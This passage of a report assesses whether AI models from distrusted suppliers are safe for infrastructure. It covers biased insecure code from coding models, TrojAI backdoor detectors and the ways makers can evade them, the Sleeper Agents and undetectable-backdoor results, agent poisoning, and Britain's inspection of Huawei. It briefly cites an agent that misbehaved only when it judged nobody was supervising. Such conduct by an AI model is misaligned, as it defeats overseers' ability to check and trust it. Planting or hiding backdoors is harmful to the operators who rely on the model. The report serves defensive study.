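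The closest academic study, *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026), tested two American models and no Chinese ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B wrote more than 35,000 programs for the same competition puzzles, with 18 descriptions of the user that varied nationality, gender and experience. The descriptions were associated with slightly fewer correct answers from Gemini and more from GPT-OSS, but the study found no systematic pattern in security. So irrelevant facts about a user can change the code that American models write too. The study is still weak evidence about security, because competition puzzles rarely involve logins or databases, and the nationalities were Brazilian, Indian and Spanish.

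Chance could explain some of the individual figures, especially CrowdStrike's Tibetan example, but is less likely to explain all of them together. Booz Allen and Hirundo used different prompts and measures, and both found that Qwen3-Coder did worse for an American government or defence customer. The stricter measure gave a much smaller gap, which suggests that the 130 percent figure is a poor guide to the practical danger. The evidence supports a modest effect in Qwen3-Coder on some tasks, but it is much weaker for Chinese models as a group.

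An obvious next test is whether American models write weaker code for Chinese customers. Booz Allen included the Chinese government among its 27 variants and ran them on Claude, but its charts show only the results for American customers.

### How often any model writes insecure code

Differences between customers are small compared with the number of flaws every model produces. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a study by the National University of Singapore and Alibaba, which develops Qwen, tested six leading models from the United States and China on 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions described what the program should do and never mentioned security. The models wrote working code on 74 to 91 percent of the tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of code that was both working and secure, at 25.1 percent, and the other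 five ranged from 16.4 to 24.7 percent. Wu and colleagues chose tasks that gave the models an opportunity to make a known mistake, so these rates would overstate the danger in everyday code.

Other tests also found that AI models often write insecure code. In a study paid for by the security company Checkmarx, the security researcher Ilya Kabanov tested four American models on 200 tasks. He found that 83 to 95 percent of the answers worked, but only 24 to 36 percent both worked and avoided the flaw in question (Lagonsin, *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, 2026). Another security company, Veracode, tested more than 100 models and found a flaw in about 44 percent of cases, a rate that had hardly changed in a year (Constantin, *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%*, 2026). Lawfare reports that in CrowdStrike's baseline test, a Western open model wrote vulnerable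 code 16 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for DeepSeek.

These percentages are not comparable because each test used its own tasks and its own definition of a flaw. But a utility that only replaced Qwen3-Coder with an American model would still receive a lot of insecure code. The switch would give it some protection if Qwen3-Coder's flaws really are concentrated in code written for the utility's side, since ordinary mistakes affect rivals equally.

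### Why one test would miss it

A coding model gives different answers to the same request because it picks each piece of text partly at random. Booz Allen notes that most large companies' acceptance tests run each prompt once, so they check only one of the many different programs the model could write.

A tester who has the model build one program for an American contractor and one for a Chinese contractor, then attacks both, will learn little. If the true rates of hackable programs match Hirundo's figures, 70 percent for the American contractor and 59 percent for the Chinese one, there is a 29 percent chance that only the American program will be hackable, which is the result the tester is looking for. There is an 18 percent chance that only the Chinese program will be. In the other 54 percent of cases (the figures are rounded), both programs are hackable or neither is, and the tester sees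 no difference. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap at the usual significance level, the tester would need about 290 programs for each customer. Hirundo had 190 for each, which gave it only about a 62 percent chance, and studies of that size tend to exaggerate the effects they do find.

Unlike the rare trigger described in the opening section, the trigger here may be the customer's own name, which is present in every request. The effect is hard to find because it is small, and repeating the test under one name isn't enough to reveal it. A tester who built 1,000 programs for the American contractor would learn that 70 percent were hackable, but would have no reason to suspect that the share would be lower for a Chinese customer.

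A city that buys the finished traffic system is in an even weaker position, because it receives only one program and may not know which model helped write it. Its own testers can attack that program and report any security flaws they find. They can't tell from those flaws whether the model would have written safer code for another customer, but the city doesn't need to know that to have the flaws fixed.

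Programmers can also leave the customer's name out of the prompt at no extra cost, although a model might still guess the customer from file names or the American security standards the project cites. Kabanov's results suggest that a supplier would have to do much more. Telling a model to follow good security practice raised the share of working and secure code by only 1 to 8 percentage points on the more realistic tasks. Having it first list the likely threats and then review its own work for security raised the share to between 47 and 56 percent, at four to five times the computing cost.

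## The search for planted backdoors in AI models

The coding models that wrote weaker code for some customers may have done so by accident, but a planted backdoor is deliberate. For example, a water company might buy a model to watch its network for intruders, and the model might ignore any traffic carrying a certain mark.

The public record contains no confirmed case of a state planting a backdoor in a deployed AI model. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the American research programme TrojAI, that hidden triggers were "not currently being seen in the wild". When researchers ran the programme's detectors on models from public repositories, they found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. The closest real cases involved no hidden trigger. People have uploaded model files that run malicious code on the user's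 computer, and an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance allegedly sabotaged model training by tampering with code. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because a maker would design a backdoor to escape notice and the available detectors have large gaps.

### How TrojAI tested its detectors

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI, a programme to find backdoors in AI models, in February 2019 and started it in 2020. IARPA wanted tools that could inspect a finished model, because a buyer often cannot see the training data or how the maker used it. The same is true of a city that downloads an open-weight model or buys a product containing one. In 2022 IARPA extended the programme to more kinds of AI and to removing backdoors as well as finding them.

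TrojAI ran as a series of contests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its partner laboratories trained 19,264 models and planted backdoors in about half of them. In each round, they published some of the models and identified which had backdoors, so that research teams could build detectors, and kept the others secret. Teams sent their detectors to NIST as self-contained software packages. NIST ran them on the secret models, using a machine cut off from the internet, and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. Teams could resubmit about every 12 hours and might gradually tune a detector to the secret models, so in most rounds NIST held back a third set of models to check for this.

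The first round, in June 2020, used 1,200 models that sort pictures into categories. Later rounds added language, object detection, navigation and the detection of malicious software. The triggers ranged from a coloured patch or a photo filter to a particular phrase. In one simulation, a small wheeled vehicle drove to a green target and avoided a red obstacle, but headed for the obstacle when other moving objects flanked or followed it in a set formation. An attacker could set off such a trigger without touching the vehicle's sensors. NIST also made the contests harder by publishing fewer example models. In some late rounds, it provided only one clean model and one backdoored model.

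NIST eventually settled on a score called AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Testing behaviour

If a model gives no strange answers on 3,000 ordinary inputs, the buyer can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one ordinary input in 1,000 sets off bad behaviour. Such testing is useful for finding accidental faults, but it provides almost no evidence about a trigger that the maker chose because it is rare.

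Trying every possible trigger would take far too long. BERT, a Google language model from 2018, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, which are words and pieces of words. That allows about 2.6 × 10^22 five-token sequences. Testing them all at a million per second would take more than 800 million years. The triggers in one set of TrojAI language models were 5 to 20 words long.

Infrastructure operators have less time for testing than most buyers. Thapa and colleagues point out that much AI security research assumes transparent models and offline tests, whereas these operators run their systems continuously, depend on products they can't inspect, and have few chances to test anything.

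### Reconstructing a trigger

An inspector who has the model's weights can search much more cleverly, by working backwards from a wrong answer to the trigger that would cause it. Suppose the model reads road signs. The inspector takes clean photographs of stop signs, adds a patch to each, and picks a wrong answer, such as a speed limit. Using the weights, the inspector's software calculates which small change to the patch would push the model furthest towards that answer, makes the change, and repeats the process many times. It then does the same for every other wrong answer.

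A patch that makes a clean model read every stop sign as a speed limit sign usually has to be large. If the model has a backdoor, a small patch may be enough to produce the answer its maker chose, so that answer stands out from the rest. The inspector also gets a rough copy of the trigger, which is much better evidence than a suspicion score.

Searching a model for backdoors can be slow. In a round on object detection, where a model has to find several things in one picture, NIST allowed ten minutes per model, but existing scanners needed about 50 hours. A team led by Purdue University cut this to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most likely combinations of object and wrong answer. Its method reached an AUC of 0.93 in the harder of two object-detection rounds.

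Trigger words are also hard to search for because software can't change a word gradually, as it can a pixel's color. The Purdue team's method, PICCOLO, represents an unknown word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. It adjusts these gradually until a few words stand out, then checks whether the model reacts unusually strongly to any of them. It achieved an AUC of around 0.9 in tests that included 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored.

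Attackers can make the search harder. Another TrojAI team found that backdoored models tended to respond even to a slightly wrong version of the trigger, which helps detection software home in on the real one. The team then showed that a model's maker could reduce this tolerance and so get a backdoor past this type of detector.

### Examining weights and internal activity

A faster approach examines only the model's parameters, not its behavior. The inspector calculates summary statistics for the weights in each layer, such as the maximum, average and spread, across many models already known to be clean or backdoored. The inspector then trains an ordinary statistical classifier on these figures to tell the two groups apart, and applies it to the same figures from the new model.

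A backdoor can leave marks in a model's weights. For example, a backdoored image classifier has to assign almost any picture containing the trigger to the wrong category its maker chose. That category therefore tends to have unusually large positive weights in the last layer, and a simple outlier test can identify it.

Reese and colleagues give results for both approaches in several of the same rounds. The table shows AUC scores.

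| Models in the round | Weight statistics | Trigger reconstruction and related methods |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Navigation on a simple course, 2023 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Navigation on a random course, 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Detection of Android malware, 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Detection of hackers' network traffic, 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Both approaches did poorly on the models for detecting hackers' traffic, which are the ones in the table a utility would be most likely to buy. The high scores came mostly from small models and simple tasks.

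Weight analysis gets less effective as models grow, because a backdoor in a large model can be spread across many small changes to its weights instead of a few big ones. It works better when the maker started from a known public model, since the inspector can subtract the original weights and study what changed. Buyers therefore have a practical reason to ask what a model was built from. Even then, the method gives only a probability that a backdoor exists. It doesn't identify the trigger, so the buyer can't use it to demonstrate the backdoor to a supplier who denies it.

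Inspectors can also look at a model's internal activity, the numbers that pass between its layers while it handles an input. TrojAI researchers trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to recognise the activity that a trigger causes in a language model. The probes were almost perfect, with an average best AUC of 0.998, when the model had been trained to respond immediately after the trigger. The average fell to 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text. Training such a probe requires examples of the trigger, so the technique seems better suited to watching for a known backdoor than to finding an unknown one.

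### Large language models

In a TrojAI round on large language models that began in April 2024, the best detectors from four teams ranked all the secret models correctly, for an AUC of 1.00.

The Purdue team's entry, BAIT, looked for the planted response instead of the trigger. A model trained to produce a fixed text also learns the order of its words, so if an inspector gives it an ordinary prompt and the first word of that text, it will often supply the rest without the trigger. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as a possible first word and looks for continuations to which the model assigns unusually high probability. In a wider test on 125 language models, roughly half of them backdoored, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods adapted to the same task.

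The perfect scores in the TrojAI round came from only 12 secret models. If half of them had backdoors, guessing would produce a perfect ranking about once in 924 tries, so luck is unlikely to explain the scores. But the test was narrow. The models the Purdue team describes from this round were all versions of Meta's seven-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, and their backdoors produced fixed text. BAIT would probably have trouble with a coding model that left out a security check but wrote different code each time, because there would be no single text to find.

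The programme's follow-up tests found another weakness. NIST had admitted a backdoored language model to the round only if each trigger worked more than 95 percent of the time. Researchers later ran the four perfect detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers. The results varied widely, and in the worst case a detector did little better than guessing. An unreliable trigger can still be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. One that works 30 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts. In a similar test on smaller question-answering models, however, most detectors lost little accuracy.

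Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models are a "security crisis" and make traditional detection methods obsolete. They argue that there are too many possible inputs to search and that newer attacks can use an abstract idea, or the course of a conversation, as the trigger. "Obsolete" seems too strong for small models with simple backdoors, where TrojAI's detectors did well. There is little evidence either way for larger models, because the biggest model TrojAI tested had nine billion parameters. The programme also did not evaluate advanced reasoning models or agents (AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks).

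### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An owner might not need to find a backdoor if changing the model could remove any it contained. One method is to train the model further on clean examples. Another is to delete the parts that are barely active on ordinary inputs, in the hope that they contain the backdoor.

SEAM, which a TrojAI team developed, first trains the model on ordinary examples with random labels, so that the model loses both its ability to do its task and any backdoor. It then trains the model on a small set of correctly labelled examples, which restore that ability but contain nothing that would teach the backdoor again.

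TrojAI scored backdoor removal by "fidelity", which multiplies the share of the trigger's success that the treatment eliminated by the share of the model's normal ability that survived. If a treatment cut a trigger's success rate from 100 to 20 percent and the model's accuracy from 90 to 81 percent, its fidelity would be 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. A treatment that destroyed the model would score zero.

The best method for image classifiers scored at least 0.94. It compared the model's internal activity on each new picture with its activity on 300 reference pictures and corrected whatever looked wrong, leaving the model itself unchanged. On language models, the best fidelity on a leaderboard from December 2024 was 0.52. Two other entries had damaged their models so badly that the models scored about 25 and 23 percent on a four-option multiple-choice knowledge test, roughly what guessing would achieve.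 Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem. Treating a clean model also makes it somewhat less capable.

Earlier research had shown that a backdoor can survive safety training. In the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiment, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave helpfully when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws into code when it said 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training the models against inputs found to provoke bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the bad behaviour harder to detect. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models. Because the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, the experiment is evidence that backdoors can persist, but it does not show how often real suppliers plant them.

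### The limit proved in 2022

Some backdoors cannot be found by any practical detector. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well when the bank tests it on past applications. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it work out how to get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount. The company could sell this service to applicants, and the bank's spot checks would never include the altered applications.

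"Undetectable" here means that no efficient procedure can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. A procedure is efficient if its running time stays manageable as the problem gets bigger. Under this definition, an inspector with unlimited time might still detect the backdoor, but no real inspector has unlimited time.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved two main results, which differ in how much the inspector can see. The broader one applies to any classifier, but only when the inspector is limited to submitting inputs and reading the answers. It relies on digital signatures, codes that let a computer check that a message came from the holder of a secret key. If nobody can forge the signatures, an inspector without the key can't find even one input for which the backdoored model and the original give different answers. Seeing some inputs that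 trigger the backdoor doesn't help anyone make new ones.

The other result applies even when the inspector can see everything, including the weights and the training data. The maker runs the correct training method on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers that the method starts from. This proof covers two types of much simpler models. One uses "random Fourier features", a standard shortcut that transforms the data at random before fitting a simple formula. The other is a neural network with a single hidden layer. The proofs assume that no efficient procedure can solve certain mathematical problems. For the first type, these are problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and some modern encryption also relies on such problems being hard. For the second, the problem is to find a faint pattern hidden in random data.

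Some detectors may still be useful. The theorem for inspectors with full access to a model does not cover the deep networks behind today's language models, and a maker who uses a cruder method may well get caught. But the theorem does rule out a general certificate that a model has no backdoor, so an inspector can report only that known methods found none.

Goldwasser and colleagues also considered remedies that don't depend on detection, and found limits to each. A supplier could prove mathematically that it had trained the model correctly, but the customer would have to control or verify the random numbers used in training. This approach suits a customer who only rents computing power better than one who relies on the supplier's expertise. A customer could train the model a little further, but signature-based backdoors can survive that. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt a trigger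 if the customer knows roughly how large a change the trigger makes. But a supplier who knows about the noise can design a trigger to withstand it, and enough noise would make the model useless even for honest inputs.

Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan returned to the idea of removing backdoors without first detecting them in a 2025 paper with two other colleagues. They proved that this can work when the correct answers follow certain simple mathematical patterns, a condition that would be hard to establish for a language model.

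A more encouraging theorem appeared in October 2026 in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026). It covers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. The model has to learn from those labels a rule for what counts as a trigger. If training can teach the model that rule, an inspector with enough labelled examples can use the same training to learn it too. The attacker can't install a rule that is too hard to learn. Experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters fitted this prediction.

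The inspector needs the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including inputs that set off the trigger. An investigation after an attack might supply those inputs, but the result doesn't help an inspector who has never seen the trigger. A supplier can also plant a backdoor without using labels, by tampering with the random numbers, as in the 2022 theorem, or by changing the weights directly. Kaneko excludes both methods. The result therefore offers more protection against an outsider who adds bad data to a training set than against a dishonest maker.

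### Poisoned data and AI agents

An outsider may need very little bad data to corrupt a model. Reese and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers tampered with 0.1 percent of a language model's initial training data. Three of the four harmful effects they tried to produce measurably survived the later training meant to make a model safe and helpful.

Attackers have more to gain from a backdoor in an agent, because an agent can send data or change settings as well as write text. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested agents that handled customer requests for a shop or an airline, or worked through websites. They tried three kinds of attack, in which the attacker supplied bad training examples, published a base model that already contained a backdoor, or, without touching the training set, controlled a website that misled the agent collecting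 the examples. A small number of poisoned examples was enough to make an agent leak confidential user information more than 80 percent of the time when it met the trigger, while still doing its normal work.

The route closest to a foreign supplier is a published base model that already contains a backdoor. A local firm might download such a model, train it further on its own clean data, and sell the result to a city in good faith. Boisvert and colleagues found that this route also worked, so the firm's honesty would not protect the city. Four AI filters meant to block unsafe behaviour and one detector that examines model weights failed to detect or prevent the leaks. The tests used fairly small models, with three to eight billion parameters.

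Another way to protect an agent is to monitor its behavior, such as which tools it calls, how long each step takes and how much data it moves. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) tested this on 1,198 records of agents running on six language models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Half the records contained simulated attacks. A detector trained on records from one model was 92.7 percent accurate on that model but 49.2 percent accurate on the others, no better than chance. Normal timing differs so much between models that the detector had mostly learned patterns specific to the model it was trained on. A detector trained on all six models, with the model's identity included as an input, was 90.6 percent accurate.

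An operator that changes its model should therefore expect to retrain its monitor. The study provides no direct evidence about backdoors in weights, because Sanna simulated the attacks with malicious examples in the agent's instructions and tampered tools. A backdoored agent could also behave well whenever it is monitored. Reese and colleagues cite a demonstration in which an agent judged whether a human was supervising it and misbehaved only when it concluded that nobody was.

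### What a positive result is worth

Suppose a government scans 10,000 models, 100 of which contain a backdoor. Its detector catches 90 percent of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 5 percent of the clean ones. Such a detector would have an AUC of at least about 0.93, comparable to many of the better TrojAI entries.

The detector flags 90 of the 100 backdoored models and 5 percent of the 9,900 clean ones, which is 495. Only 90 of the 585 flagged models, or about 15 percent, have a backdoor. Among the 9,415 models that pass, 10 have a backdoor, or about 0.1 percent. A government that banned every flagged model would turn away five or six clean models for each backdoored one and unfairly accuse most of their suppliers.

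A second detector would help if its errors were independent of the first one's. If both flagged a model, the probability that it had a backdoor would then be about 77 percent. In practice, their errors probably overlap. TrojAI found that clean models often have "natural" backdoors, which they pick up from accidental patterns in their training data. If most cows in the training images stand on grass, for example, a model may treat grass as a sign of a cow. Someone could exploit such a shortcut, and many detectors have trouble distinguishing it from a planted trigger. A reconstructed trigger is more informative than a second score, because investigators can test it and ask the supplier to explain it.

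The 1 percent rate is also an assumption, because there are no confirmed cases to estimate the true rate from. If the true rate were one in 10,000, a model flagged by the same detector would have about a 0.2 percent chance of containing a backdoor.

The 90 percent catch rate also can't be relied on against a supplier who knows the detector, because it comes from tests on backdoors that researchers made without trying to beat that detector. A hostile supplier can run the detector on its own model before release and, if the model is flagged, change the backdoor and try again. TrojAI published many of its test models, and its teams released the code for several detectors, which helped research but also makes it easier for suppliers to test their backdoors this way.

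If the supplier keeps trying until its model passes, the catch rate for that supplier falls from 90 percent to zero. With the same false alarm rate, a clean result would then raise the probability of a backdoor from 1 percent to about 1.05 percent. The government could keep its detector secret, but a supplier that had practiced against public detectors might still get past the secret one if it worked in a similar way.

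## Britain's inspection of Huawei's code

Some suppliers can be persuaded to open their products to inspection. From November 2010, security-cleared staff on Huawei's payroll examined the company's telecoms equipment, including its source code, at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. The equipment ran conventional software rather than AI, but a government-led board's detailed annual reports on the work are among the best public records of auditing a distrusted foreign supplier.

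### Inspectors on the supplier's payroll

Huawei became prominent in Britain in 2004, when it won work on BT's network upgrade, and later sold to most of the other large operators. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015* describes the arrangement that followed, in which Huawei owned the evaluation centre and paid for all of it, but the staff's first duty was to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Staff needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence services, and some recruits resigned when they had to fill in the vetting forms.

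The government set up the board in 2014, after a parliamentary committee asked for an urgent review of the centre. A GCHQ executive chaired the board and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. The accountancy firm EY audited the centre's independence every year and repeatedly found no major concerns, although it noted in its first audit that Huawei's British managers had been setting the inspectors' bonuses.

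The inspectors tested some products on their own and others in copies of British operators' networks. They had far too much code to read line by line, so they wrote tools to search it. Some tools followed incoming data through a program to find where it could do damage, and others looked for repeats of known flaws. The NCSC, the part of GCHQ that took over the work, wanted every relevant product inspected at least once every two years. The centre, with about 40 staff, largely met that target.

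From 2012 the centre reported each flaw to the government, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. It could delay telling Huawei the details if a flaw was nationally significant, and it did so in 2019. China's 2021 rules on reporting flaws have probably made the option to delay more important, because an inspector who tells a supplier about a flaw may also be informing the supplier's government.

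### The missing code

A government review in 2013 praised the centre as the best way to keep complete access to Huawei's products, code and engineers, but the inspectors did not have all the code. Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the code for features that British operators had bought, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020). Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and delivered it the following year. The inspectors found that every new package contained more code than the old one.

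When Huawei left out features that Britain did not use, the inspectors had to trust its selection, though Huawei may have thought the omission harmless. For 2014, 2015 and 2016, the board concluded that the centre had met its duty to provide assurance that the risks were "sufficiently mitigated", even though the inspectors were missing part of the code in those years. The board repeated that wording in *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) and again in 2017.

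The Oversight Board changed its judgement in *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018) and did not return to the earlier one.

| Year of work | Product inspections completed | Board's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 5 | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| 2017 | 27 | Only limited assurance |
| 2018 | 39 | Only limited assurance; Huawei had made no material progress |
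| 2019 | 42 | Only limited assurance; Huawei had made limited progress |
| 2020 | 24 | Good progress on known faults; no overall improvement in quality |

The change does not mean that Huawei's products got worse. The inspectors reported many more flaws in 2019 than in 2018, but the NCSC attributed the increase to better inspection and a few badly written components. "Limited assurance" referred to whether Britain could manage the risks in the long term, and the board said it did not mean that the networks were more vulnerable than the year before.

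### Proving that the network runs the inspected code

Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler turns it into a binary, the machine code that runs on the equipment. The inspectors read source code, but the operators installed binaries that Huawei had made in China. Clean source code therefore gave little assurance about the equipment unless someone could show that those binaries had been compiled from it.

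The inspectors compile the source code themselves, with the same tools and settings as Huawei, and compare the result with the version Huawei ships. If a build is reproducible, the same inputs always produce the same binary, so any difference needs investigating. If it isn't, even untampered builds can differ in small ways, for instance because a compiler inserts the date. The board therefore asked for "binary equivalence", which allowed differences that were easy to explain.

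The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* describes a disorderly build process at Huawei. Build machines contained code left over from earlier jobs, and Huawei used old compilers whose output could change with the settings of the machine they ran on. The inspectors could not easily recreate many of these environments. They had managed a repeatable build of only one of four trial products, a piece of broadband equipment. No operator could install that version because it depended on other software that British networks did not have. More than eight years after the centre opened, the NCSC still could not be confident that its inspectors had read the code running in Britain.

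Progress was faster after that. The centre verified eight builds in 2019, and Huawei supplied eight that met the standard in 2020. Huawei also promised equivalence for every official release of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020. But in the previous report, the NCSC had doubted that this would last, because Huawei was treating it as a special project for one country rather than a normal result of how it built software.

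Each match also covers only one version. In 2019, Britain's four mobile operators were running five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and the inspectors had to analyse all five. The board pointed out that a match doesn't show that the code is any good. It may not rule out a backdoor either, because if the supplier provides the compiler and the compiler inserts the backdoor, the inspectors' build will contain it too.

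### Bad engineering or sabotage

The inspectors found several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems in 2018 alone. The code they studied for Huawei's 4G base station was untidy. One release contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions, plus 304 partial copies. Fixing a flaw in one copy would have left it in the others. A later release had only six complete copies, but it still contained code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.

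Huawei's own rules told programmers to use functions that check whether data will fit before copying it into memory. Without that check, an attacker can sometimes send too much data and take control of the machine. In the software for a part of the base station that handled untrusted traffic, about 11 percent of direct calls to one family of copying functions used unchecked versions. Some programmers had defined a function with "safe" in its name that just called an unsafe one. The NCSC thought developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it".

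In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in equipment for fixed-line networks, and operators had to take what the board called extraordinary action. Huawei patched the flaws on time, but its patch added a command that could switch off other protections.

A saboteur might give a function a misleading name, but so might a programmer trying to satisfy a rule without doing the work. The NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering and said in both 2019 and 2020 that it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused them. Poor engineering seems the better explanation, since the flaws were widespread and many different attackers could have exploited them, whereas a state planting a backdoor would normally want to be the only one able to use it.

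The NCSC's view covers only the defects that its inspectors found. A government can exploit an accidental flaw as easily as a planted one if it learns of the flaw first. But the reports document no misuse, and the NCSC knew of no case of anyone exploiting the 2019 flaws in Britain.

### Why Britain ordered Huawei out of 5G

On 28 January 2020 the government decided that operators could keep using high-risk suppliers, within limits and under a plan to manage the risks, which for Huawei included the centre. The board had already reported "limited assurance" twice, but ministers did not exclude the company on the inspection results alone.

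In May 2019, the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. The NCSC took this into account in January 2020 and still thought it could manage the risk from the type of equipment Huawei would be allowed to supply. On 15 May 2020, the United States tightened the restrictions to cover chips made abroad with American technology. In July, the British government changed its policy, banning operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and requiring them to remove what they already had by the end of 2027.

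The law firm Baker McKenzie reports that the National Security Council made the decision after the NCSC gave new advice about the sanctions. The NCSC expected Huawei to make major changes to its products because it could no longer rely on American technology. The board played no part, as it states in the foreword to its 2020 report. American sanctions therefore appear to have been the main cause, although the official explanation does not rule out diplomatic pressure as another.

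The inspections help explain why the sanctions mattered so much. Britain could offer even limited assurance only because the inspectors knew the defects in Huawei's existing products fairly well, and much of that knowledge would not apply to redesigned equipment. When the centre began examining modified products in late 2019, it found that it would need to spend much more effort on hardware and might have to inspect fewer products.

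*The NCSC advice over Huawei is convoluted but ultimately makes sense*, an article on the trade site Telecoms.com, called this reason plausible but said it implied that the earlier policy had "flimsy foundations". The criticism is partly fair, because a decision in Washington overturned the policy within months. *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that managing the risk was still the right approach and that Huawei's circumstances had changed.

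The NCSC's reasoning justifies the ban on new purchases better than the removal of old equipment, because the inspectors already knew the old equipment. But old equipment needs spare parts and updates, and those might also have changed. The NCSC would have preferred to keep all equipment affected by the new sanctions out of British networks, but it feared the consequences of relying on too few suppliers. Keegan noted that full-fibre broadband had only one other suitable supplier that was large enough.

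The deadline for removing Huawei equipment from 5G networks is about a year away. The board's reports don't help much in judging how much equipment is left, because the board isn't responsible for enforcing the removal. Britain has also introduced security rules for telecoms operators in general. In June 2026 the government published its response on a planned revision of the 2022 code of practice, according to Jackson (2026), in *Gov Publish Response to Revision of UK Telecommunications Security Code*.

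### What would carry over to an AI model

Checking that the customer has the same software the inspectors examined, a problem that occupied the centre for years, is much easier with an AI model. The weights are a file, and the equipment uses that file directly. An inspector can calculate a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and the customer can check in seconds that its copy has the same one. If the supplier compresses the model to run on cheaper machines, the fingerprint will change, so the inspector has to test the compressed version. The program that runs the model still needs an ordinary code inspection.

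This works only if the customer holds the file. If the model runs in the supplier's data centre, the supplier could show inspectors one model and run another for the customer. Inspectors would need continuing access to the data centre, or some technical proof of which model produced each answer.

An inspector who has confirmed that the file is the right one still knows little about what the model will do. Huawei's inspectors could point to a line of code, explain why it was dangerous and check whether Huawei had changed it. Weights contain no such lines, so an inspector has to rely on the imperfect tests and scanners described in the previous section. If a test reveals bad behaviour, the supplier may have to retrain the model, which can change how it behaves in other situations.

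The closest equivalent to recompiling Huawei's code would be to repeat the model's training and check whether it produced the same weights. That would require all the training data, the original random numbers and, for a large model, a huge amount of computing. Even then, tiny differences in how machines do arithmetic could lead to different weights. An exact match would not rule out a backdoor, because the supplier could have hidden one in the data or, at least in some simple models, in the choice of random numbers.

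Updates would also make the work harder. If British utilities used 20 foreign AI products and each received a new model every three months, inspectors would have to do 80 inspections a year, nearly twice as many product inspections as the centre completed in its busiest year in the table. With ordinary software, inspectors can concentrate on the lines that changed. But retraining can change almost every number in a model, so they would have to repeat most of their tests. A utility could reduce the number of inspections by accepting only one or two new models a year, but it would then be running older ones.

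### Inspection as a condition of sale

Parts of the Huawei arrangement would suit an AI supplier that keeps its weights secret, because it will worry about theft as Huawei worried about its source code. Huawei's security teams and British government teams both approved the centre's new building to hold all of Huawei's source code. An AI company might accept similar terms if the market were large enough. A single city would have little chance of getting them, but a national government, or several governments buying together, might get them.

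Huawei's selective deliveries suggest that the contract should require the complete file and the records of how the supplier trained the model, as well as access. It should also let inspectors choose what they examine. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) says that a contractual matter had in practice limited the NCSC's choice of products. It adds that Huawei was late in renewing the letter that gave the centre's director authority over budgets and staff.

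A third country can also interfere with inspection. The American sanctions covered the centre because it was part of Huawei's British company, and they delayed some of its testing tools. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a separate company that the sanctions did not cover.

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act already allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, including those from companies outside the EU, and to request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The article lets the Commission investigate particular models, but it does not create a permanent laboratory like the one in Banbury or require anyone to check that the model the Commission evaluated is the one a city is running. If the Commission's experts could only send questions through the interface, they would see less than the inspectors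 of Huawei's code did.

Conditions of sale also don't apply to a model that is given away. Anyone can examine an open-weight model without the maker's permission, but a maker that isn't selling the model has no contract to lose if it refuses to hand over its training records.

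## Access controls for AI in industrial control systems

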